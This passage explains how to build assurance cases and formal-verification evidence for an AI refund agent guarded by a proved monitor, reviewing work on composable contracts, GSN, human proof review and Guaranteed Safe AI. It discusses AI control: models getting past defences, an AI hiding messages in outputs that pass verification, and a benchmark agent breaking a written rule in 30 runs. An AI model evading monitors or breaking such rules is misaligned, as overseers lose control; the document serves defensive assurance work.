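Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that composes contracts for vehicles with learned components. Evidence for a contract can be a Lean proof, a set of simulated tests or a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence gives a minimum probability p that the contract holds, with a confidence c. For two components, the tool applies the union bound:

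p = p1 + p2 − 1, with confidence c1 × c2

Multiplying the confidences assumes that the evidence is independent, but this assumption hardly matters at high confidence. Two confidences of 99.9% combine to 99.8% with or without independence.

The first test used a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the software takes the median. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, two of the three values lie within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median does too, regardless of the camera's estimate. This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could use all eight hours of testing on the rest.

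Vin and colleagues established that the distance estimate is accurate with probability at least 95.59%, and assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability at least 99%. The union bound then gives a probability of at least 94.59% for the whole car, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same testing time gave 91.55%. They describe this baseline as testing the system as a whole, but their results show that it also combines tests of the distance estimate with the 99% assumption about the brakes.

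In a second test, a simulated drone flew along a wall in wind. The bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing alone, and no simulated flight failed in either analysis. The improvement comes from about 2,000 scenes that the tool counted as successes because a proof covered them. The proof relies on assumptions about the drone's sensors and its response to commands. If one of these is false, the higher figure may be false too.

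### Chaining certificates for model outputs

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) composes Lean certificates for the structured outputs of language models. Each action's certificate establishes one condition on the state before the action and another on the state after it. Two certificates can be chained only if the state after the first action equals the state before the second. A Lean theorem then guarantees that every step in the chain meets its conditions.

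Another theorem concerns small changes to the input. Each stage of a pipeline has a margin m, the largest change it tolerates, and a gain g, the most by which it can magnify a smaller change. The whole pipeline tolerates any change smaller than

B = min(m1, m2 / g1, m3 / (g1 × g2), …)

If the margins are 0.5 and 0.6 and the first stage has a gain of 2, B is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.6/2, so B is 0.3. Lean has checked the proof for two stages, but the general version has been proved only on paper. The certificate covers changes in a user's wording only if they are on a list chosen in advance.

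Koomullil also proposes an "assurance card" that would combine all the certificates for one reply into a single record. Nobody has tested the card in a working system, and the numbers in its two worked examples are invented. The tests so far cover certificates separately. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, a certificate that relies on an AI model to judge whether a source contradicts a claim caught every contradiction Koomullil inserted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%.

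To test the action certificates, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals into the work of a file-managing agent. The certificates blocked 12 (67%), while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five (28%). Neither blocked any of six harmless actions, such as deletions. The 67% was well below Koomullil's target of 95%, but five of the six unsafe proposals that got through were deletions that the rules allowed because they were within the agent's limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file. A rule protected such files from deletion, but no rule prevented moving them.

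## Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a written account of how the theorem about the monitor, the table of contracts and the failure rates fit together, and where the gaps are. The shop's owner needs it because those pieces alone aren't enough to decide whether to switch the refund agent on.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "only the monitor can start a payment". Evidence is something an outsider can inspect, such as a test report or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes the claim. Context defines the claim's terms and where it applies, for example that "refund" includes refunds clerks make by hand. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without evidence.

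Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents an assurance case as a tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club sets out its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN is the most used graphical notation for assurance cases, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A rectangle holds a claim ("goal"), a parallelogram an argument ("strategy") and a circle a piece of evidence ("solution"). Arrows with solid heads link a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is still undeveloped. Indented text can also represent the same case.

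GSN also has symbols for objections, which engineers call defeaters. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt its support. A bank statement showing a payment that the monitor never allowed would rebut the claim "only the monitor can start a payment". If the testers tried only half of the shop's programs, the claim may still be true, but their test is not good evidence for it.

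### One module for each component

Assurance cases can become very large. Yu and colleagues mention one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Rechecking all of that after every software update would be laborious.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed a modular form of GSN to address this problem in aircraft whose functions share computers and can move from one computer to another. A separate case for every possible arrangement would cost too much, and a case for only one arrangement would be out of date after the next change. Kelly therefore gives each component its own module of argument and evidence. Each module's interface lists the claims the module supports, the evidence and context it uses, and any claims that other modules have to support.

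A module can cite another module's public claim through an "away goal", a box that contains the claim and the name of the module that supports it. Kelly compares this to specifying a program by what it relies on and what it guarantees, which is also how contracts work. The two modules' claims must match, and their evidence and context must also be consistent.

Suppose the context of the shop's payment module specifies amounts in dollars, and the shop then moves to the provider that uses cents. To find out what to recheck, one marks every claim that depends on the changed statement, then every claim that depends on those, and so on up the tree. The search stops at any module whose public claim is shown to still hold. Once the converter between cents and dollars is in place and the payment module's claims hold again, nobody has to recheck the monitor's module.

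This works only if someone recorded the unit. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that people often don't record context and assumptions, and then have to investigate to recognise what a change affects.

### The refund agent's case

The outline below has one module for each of five conditions. Every leaf has one of four labels:

- PROVED: a proof checker has accepted a proof of the claim.
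- TESTED: the claim held in every case that somebody tried.
- MEASURED: a sample gives a limit on how often the claim fails.
- ASSUMED: the shop relies on the claim without such evidence.

The test results and sample sizes are invented.

```
1  No refund breaks the four rules.
   Context: all refunds at this shop, including those clerks make
   Argument: Every refund goes through the monitor, which applies
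   the policy to accurate information. The policy matches the rules,
   and the software underneath works and stays unchanged.
```

   1.1  MONITOR: It allows a call only if the policy holds for
        the call, the facts it receives and its log.
        1.1.1  This is true for every call, all facts and any log.
               PROVED: theorem in Lean
        1.1.2  No second call can come between the check of the
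               log and the new entry.
               TESTED: 10,000 pairs of simultaneous calls

   1.2  PAYMENTS: Every refund passes the monitor.
        1.2.1  The payment tool rejects any request without the
               monitor's key.
               TESTED: attempts from every other program
        1.2.2  Each payment on the provider's statement matches a
               call that the monitor allowed.
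               MEASURED: 6,000 payments, no mismatch
        1.2.3  Nobody gives the key to another program.
               ASSUMED

   1.3  RECORDS: The monitor's facts are true.
        1.3.1  The database names the right owner of the order.
               MEASURED: 3,000 refund calls, no error
        1.3.2  The customer really gave the recorded confirmation.
               MEASURED: 1,500 refund calls, no error
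        1.3.3  The log includes all refunds from before the
               monitor's installation.
               TESTED: comparison with old bank statements

   1.4  POLICY: The formal policy matches the four rules.
        1.4.1  If every refund obeys the policy, no order gets two.
               PROVED: induction, checked in Lean
        1.4.2  "Owner", "confirmed" and "refund" mean the same in
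               the policy as they do to the shop.
               ASSUMED, after two members of staff read the policy

   1.5  PLATFORM: The trusted computing base works, and nobody
        can tamper with it.
        1.5.1  The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
               TESTED: an independent checker agrees
        1.5.2  The compiler, operating system and processor run
               the monitor as Lean defines it.
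               ASSUMED
        1.5.3  The server runs the program that the theorem is about.
               TESTED: comparison of checksums at every start
        1.5.4  The agent cannot change the monitor, policy or log.
               TESTED: attempts from the agent's account
```

Only two of the 14 leaves are proofs. The other 12 vary in how doubtful they are, but if any one of them fails, the top claim could be false even though both theorems are true.

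The three measured leaves also can't support the top claim that no refund breaks a rule. If 3,000 independent refund calls contain no wrong owner, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The same calculation gives limits of 0.2% for confirmations and 0.05% for payments that bypass the monitor. The three limits add up to 0.35% of refunds, and the shop can be at least 85% confident that all three hold. It should either reword the claim as "at most 0.35% of refunds break a rule" or find better evidence.

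A reviewer would probably also challenge leaf 1.5.1. Two independent checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support for the monitor's proof without showing that the proof is wrong. The shop can answer it by rerunning the proof on the repaired checkers.

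The decoder, the kernels and the router don't appear in the outline. If the decoder let an invalid amount through, the monitor would deny the call. If a faulty kernel made the model generate a call for the wrong refund, the monitor would check that call like any other. Proofs about these components may be useful for other reasons, but they don't strengthen this claim.

### Replacing the language model

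Suppose the shop replaces its language model with a newer one. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a useful rule for this case. It defines a deployment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and credits evidence only to the deployment it came from, unless there is an argument for applying it to another.

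| Branch | With the new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Monitor | Survives | The theorem and the timing test concern calls, whatever wrote them |
| 1.2 Payments | Survives if the model brings no new tools | A model with its own web browser might reach the provider's website |
| 1.3 Records | Needs new measurements | The new model may request refunds for different kinds of order |
| 1.4 Policy | Survives | The rules and their formal version haven't changed |
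| 1.5 Platform | Survives except for leaf 1.5.4 | A more capable model may get past defences that stopped the old one |

Changing the model can also invalidate the evidence in the records branch, even though the database is the same, because the shop measured errors per refund call. If the records of gift orders are often wrong and the new model requests more refunds for gifts, the error rate rises. A check of every order in the database would still be valid after the change if it found no errors.

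Changing the model matters little for confirmations if customers give them by pressing a button, but if the model infers consent from the chat, leaf 1.3.2 needs entirely new evidence.

Most of the case, including both proofs, therefore still holds after the model changes. This is the main practical benefit of putting the guarantee in the monitor, since companies change their models often.

### A claim that no proof supports

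The shop's owner may care just as much about a second claim:

```
2  The agent never misleads a customer.
   2.1  The model writes no misleading replies.
        UNDEVELOPED: no exact definition of "misleading"
   2.2  The classifier stops any misleading reply that the
        model does write.
        MEASURED: it catches 80% of a labelled sample
```

The 80% is again an invented figure, and any figure below 100% leaves "never" without support. None of the proved components can help:

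| Component | What its theorem establishes | Why claim 2 could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Refund calls obey the policy | The monitor doesn't check replies |
| Decoder | The output has a valid form | A false sentence can have a valid form |
| Kernels | The GPU computes the intended function | That function may produce misleading replies |
| Router | The request goes to the model that the rules select | That model may mislead the customer |

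A kernel proof could play a minor part by helping to show that the model in use is the one the shop tested. But the tests would still have to support the claim, and they can only support a weaker one. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find none misleading, the shop can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of replies mislead. With 100,000 replies a year, that allows for up to 300 misleading ones. The result also depends on the reviewers' judgment of what counts as misleading.

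The shop can make part of the claim provable by having a small program handle that part instead of the model. For example, the program could read the monitor's log and write the sentence about the refund ("We have sent your refund of 40 dollars for payment"). The shop could then prove that this sentence always matches the log. The model would still write the rest of the reply and could contradict the sentence there.

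### Machine-checked cases and human review

Leaf 1.4.2, which concerns whether the formal policy means what the shop intended, depends on people reading the policy. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a similar review took for real software. It describes Accord, a system in which AI agents write specifications and proofs for C libraries, the proof assistant Rocq checks the proofs, and people review whether the specifications match the requirements.

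Their simplest example shows why proofs about single functions are not enough. A library has one function that adds an item to a list and another that returns the list's length. The length function works only if the length fits in an ordinary integer. The first contract for the adding function guaranteed only that some list would be in memory afterwards. This is provable but doesn't specify the list's length, so a program that adds two items to an empty list and then calls the length function can't be proved safe. The improved contract guarantees that the result is the old list with the new item in front.

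Accord finds such gaps by building an interface protocol, which describes the order in which functions may be called and what each call must establish for the next. Rocq then checks that the functions' contracts support every permitted step. People must still judge whether the protocol permits the right sequences.

| Code | Functions | Lines of C | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 10 | 135 | 0.17 hours |
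| Search tree, first version | 12 | 287 | 3.62 hours |
| Search tree, second version | 9 | 226 | 2.00 hours |
| AES encryption, from Contiki | 10 | 360 | 0.57 hours |
| SHA-256/224 hashing | 25 | 1,418 | 7.29 hours |
| Classic McEliece encryption | 138 | 2,698 | 4.00 hours |
| ML-DSA digital signatures | 55 | 1,502 | 8.00 hours |

The proofs show that all 259 functions are memory-safe; for example, the functions never read outside the memory they own. For the second search tree and ML-DSA, the proofs also show that the functions compute the right results, under stated assumptions. Review is estimated at 25.65 hours, compared with up to 2,695 hours of machine time and half a million lines of Rocq.

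Larger code did not always take longer to review. McEliece has more than five times as many functions as the hashing code but took little more than half as long. This may be partly because the reviewers, who were engineers and doctoral students, had different amounts of experience. The review times are also estimates. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers can miss an omission or an unjustified restriction.

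In one case, a reviewer's question about a restriction exposed a bug. An older version of another signature module, SLH-DSA, had a function that stores random bytes and one that selects the algorithm. Accord's contract for the storing function required the program to select the algorithm first, although the function's own proof didn't need this. The reviewer checked what happens if the bytes are stored first. The code accepts zero bytes because no algorithm has set a length yet. Selecting the algorithm then sets the length to 16, and a later function copies 16 bytes from a zero-length block of memory. If the reviewer had just approved the restriction, the proof would have been valid but the bug would have remained in the library. The library's developers have since fixed it.

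### Keeping the case up to date

A team that changes its software every week can't rebuild its assurance case by hand each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao proposes building the case into the software that tests and releases new versions. In this Composable Assurance Framework, each piece of evidence is a machine-readable record with six parts: the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the conditions, and a link to the evidence. The link includes a checksum of the file the record describes. If the file changes, the checksum no longer matches, and the system rechecks only what depends on that file.

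The framework also has rules for calculating new values from old ones. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%. The system computes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is right for the collection but not necessarily for the answers. If customers ask mostly about the new documents, the relevant figure is closer to 80%. Another of Zhao's rules assigns the lower of two models' robustness scores to the pair when they vote together, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao describes the rule as conservative, but the true robustness can be lower. If the models fail on different inputs and the system needs both to be right, it could be robust on only 40% of inputs. The assurance case should treat any rule for combining evidence as a claim and support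 it.

In Zhao's example, a monitoring program finds after release that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy alerts the engineers above 3% and restores the previous version above 4%. Zhao presents one worked example, not a trial in a company, and acknowledges that the method suits quantities better than judgements. For judgements, Zhao suggests that a release could depend on an expert's signed approval.

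*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) attaches run-time monitors to individual GSN claims. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, it reopens the claim and attaches the log. A second kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for a claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. When engineers later repair the system, they can start with the reopened claims.

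For the shop, a program could compare the payment provider's statement with the monitor's log every night. Any payment without a matching decision would reopen claim 1.2 the next morning. With only a yearly audit, a forgotten script might run for months before anyone noticed.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have designed their monitors but not yet built them. They have built a tool that redraws part of the assurance case when the results of one verification program change, and demonstrated it on a simple model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. They still link the results of their other verification program by hand.

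### The residual

An assurance case can look complete when it isn't, because it shows only the claims somebody thought to include. Huang's framework includes a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Huang calls what remains the residual.

Huang tested this on 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent from τ²-bench, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs. Huang then added other methods one at a time and counted how many runs at least one method had flagged:

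| Method added | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring of the outcome | 231 |
| Checker for 19 written rules | 391 |
| Check that the agent's own facts support its action | 401 |
| Trained early-warning monitor | 407 |

One rule forbids restoring a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30, and the benchmark scored 22 of those as successes. A gate that refuses such calls would have stopped all 30. With the gate, the rule holds exactly, provided that every relevant call passes through the gate and the record doesn't change between the check and the action. Without the gate, the ledger lists the rule as broken. The guarantee covers only what the record shows, because none of the methods can observe whether the contract has really ended.

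In another run, the agent looked up a customer's data use twice, correctly told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold the customer more data for two dollars. This broke none of the written rules. The check on the agent's own facts caught the mistake, because the sale would have been justified only if the data had run out. The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by issuing a refund for a lamp that the customer had said arrived intact.

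The residual includes the 49 runs that no method flagged. These runs may be fine, but each method checks only for its own kind of failure, so the lack of a flag is not evidence that the agent did everything right.

The gap also includes requirements that are unaddressed or not yet established, and counting successful runs closes it only slowly. The agent never made more than one tool call per message in any of the 456 runs, but these were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Huang therefore counts only 114 independent cases, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate with 95% confidence. Treating all 456 runs as independent would have given 0.66%. The shop's 3,000 refund calls would also count as fewer independent cases if many came from the same few customers.

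The hardest part of the residual is the requirements that nobody has written down. In Huang's example, the agent receives true facts selected to mislead it. Every fact passes a check, the agent breaks no rule, and its action fits the facts it has. The problem is where the facts came from and what they left out. A customer could truthfully tell the refund agent that a lamp arrived on Monday and is now broken, but leave out that it fell off a table on Tuesday. Once somebody notices the trick, the shop can make the agent ask how the damage happened, but nobody can add a requirement to the ledger before somebody has thought of it.

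### What standards ask for

Several industries already expect assurance cases. Yu and colleagues report that the US regulators of medicines and road safety promote them, as do standards including DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, and UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles. The company that builds a system usually writes and reviews the case, and the authority then looks for serious flaws in its reasoning or evidence.

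Yu and colleagues tried four language models as reviewers. The models found some real problems but also reported some that didn't exist, and their advice was often too general to be useful, so people still had to refine the reviews. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that at least one guideline, F3269-17 for unmanned aircraft, endorses guarding AI components with conventionally engineered ones that check them during operation. They also describe a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the USA, which asks for three things after the engineers have settled the requirements. For the refund monitor these would be:

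- Intent: the formal policy captures the shop's four rules.
- Correctness: the program implements the policy.
- Innocuity: anything in the program that the rules don't call for does no harm.

The refund agent's case covers intent in branch 1.4 and correctness in branch 1.1, but no branch clearly covers innocuity. If a developer left in a test command that deletes the log, the theorem about allowed calls would still be true, because it holds for any log, including an empty one. But once the command had run, the monitor would pay a second refund for the same order if the customer confirmed again. The shop should add a leaf stating that the program has no such extra commands.

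### How much to assume about the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby want systems whose safety depends as little as possible on the AI. They call this the "dependability" approach and distinguish it from a "trustworthiness" approach of trying to gain confidence in the AI itself. They accept that many systems will need some of both.

Their main argument is that testing alone cannot practically show that a system is reliable enough for the most critical uses. Aircraft makers aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If a system runs for n hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will survive another n hours is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe that the system contains no faults, n hours without failure can support confidence in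 about 10n more. A company can then start with a few aircraft and build up confidence year by year. Engineers can have such reasons for a small monitor that they fully understand, but not for a large neural network.

This argument is strongest where a simple guard can obtain all the information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, which ordinary navigation equipment can check. The refund monitor is another example. But a guard for a self-driving car needs to locate pedestrians, which usually requires AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A formally verified braking rule would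 have been of little use with that information.

They are even more doubtful about general guards for language models. If somebody asks a model to rewrite a text, the guard can't distinguish a student who is plagiarizing from a person who wants help with a foreign language. They therefore recommend that language model developers provide interfaces that let other companies add guards for their own applications.

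Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI are more ambitious and want to prove claims about the effects of an AI system's actions in the world. Their design has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings respond to the AI's outputs; a safety specification; and a verifier, which checks each output against both. The refund monitor resembles the verifier, but its world model covers only a database. A Guaranteed Safe AI version might try to prove that no customer receives money for a lamp that arrived intact, which would require a model of parcels, couriers and customers.

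Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any such proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the behaviour of the onboard software but not the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by supporters of the approach, answers part of this well. A model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs in the safe direction. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The braking formula for the shop's robot errs in the safe direction because it assumes the longest delay and the weakest brakes. If measurements contradict the model, a run-time monitor can switch to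 a more cautious controller.

The post applies the same idea to biology. Dickson had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body. The post replies that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells, and confirm that none of them lets the virus in. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It simplifies the problem, but the proof would still depend on the claim that these pairs are the only way in, and on models of each interaction that err in the safe direction. In an assurance case, both would be leaf claims that somebody has to support with experiments. The modelers would also need to know which direction is safe, and in the wet floor example an engineer could easily miss a condition that makes braking worse.

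Critics raise a similar doubt about specifications. The post quotes Tom Dietterich's comment that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect account of everything we don't know. Supporters reply that they can do without a complete definition of safety and specify only which states a particular system must avoid, or that a backup controller can still recover, as in the Simplex architecture. They think the approach is most useful where the science is well understood, as in power grids and supply chains, and concede that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. They therefore offer no more help than Bloomfield and Rushby with the claim that the refund agent never misleads a customer.

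The supporters have an answer to the worry that a very capable AI could hide a harmful message or side effect in an output that passes every check. If the verifier accepts an output only with a proof that it is the single correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or give none, which conveys at most one bit of information. The refund monitor comes close to this. Once a customer has confirmed 40 dollars for order 7314, the monitor allows only a 40-dollar refund for that order, so the model can decide whether to request the refund but not how much it is. However, the model also chooses when to send the request, and there is no such restriction on the reply it writes.

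Both sides expected AI models to make proofs much easier to produce, and they were right: AI models now write millions of lines of proof. They disagreed about how much AI would help with world models and specifications. The supporters expected it to help people write them, while Dickson thought they would remain the hard part. On specifications, the evidence so far favours Dickson. Google DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications even for libsignal's cryptography, which is defined far more exactly than a power grid or a parcel delivery.
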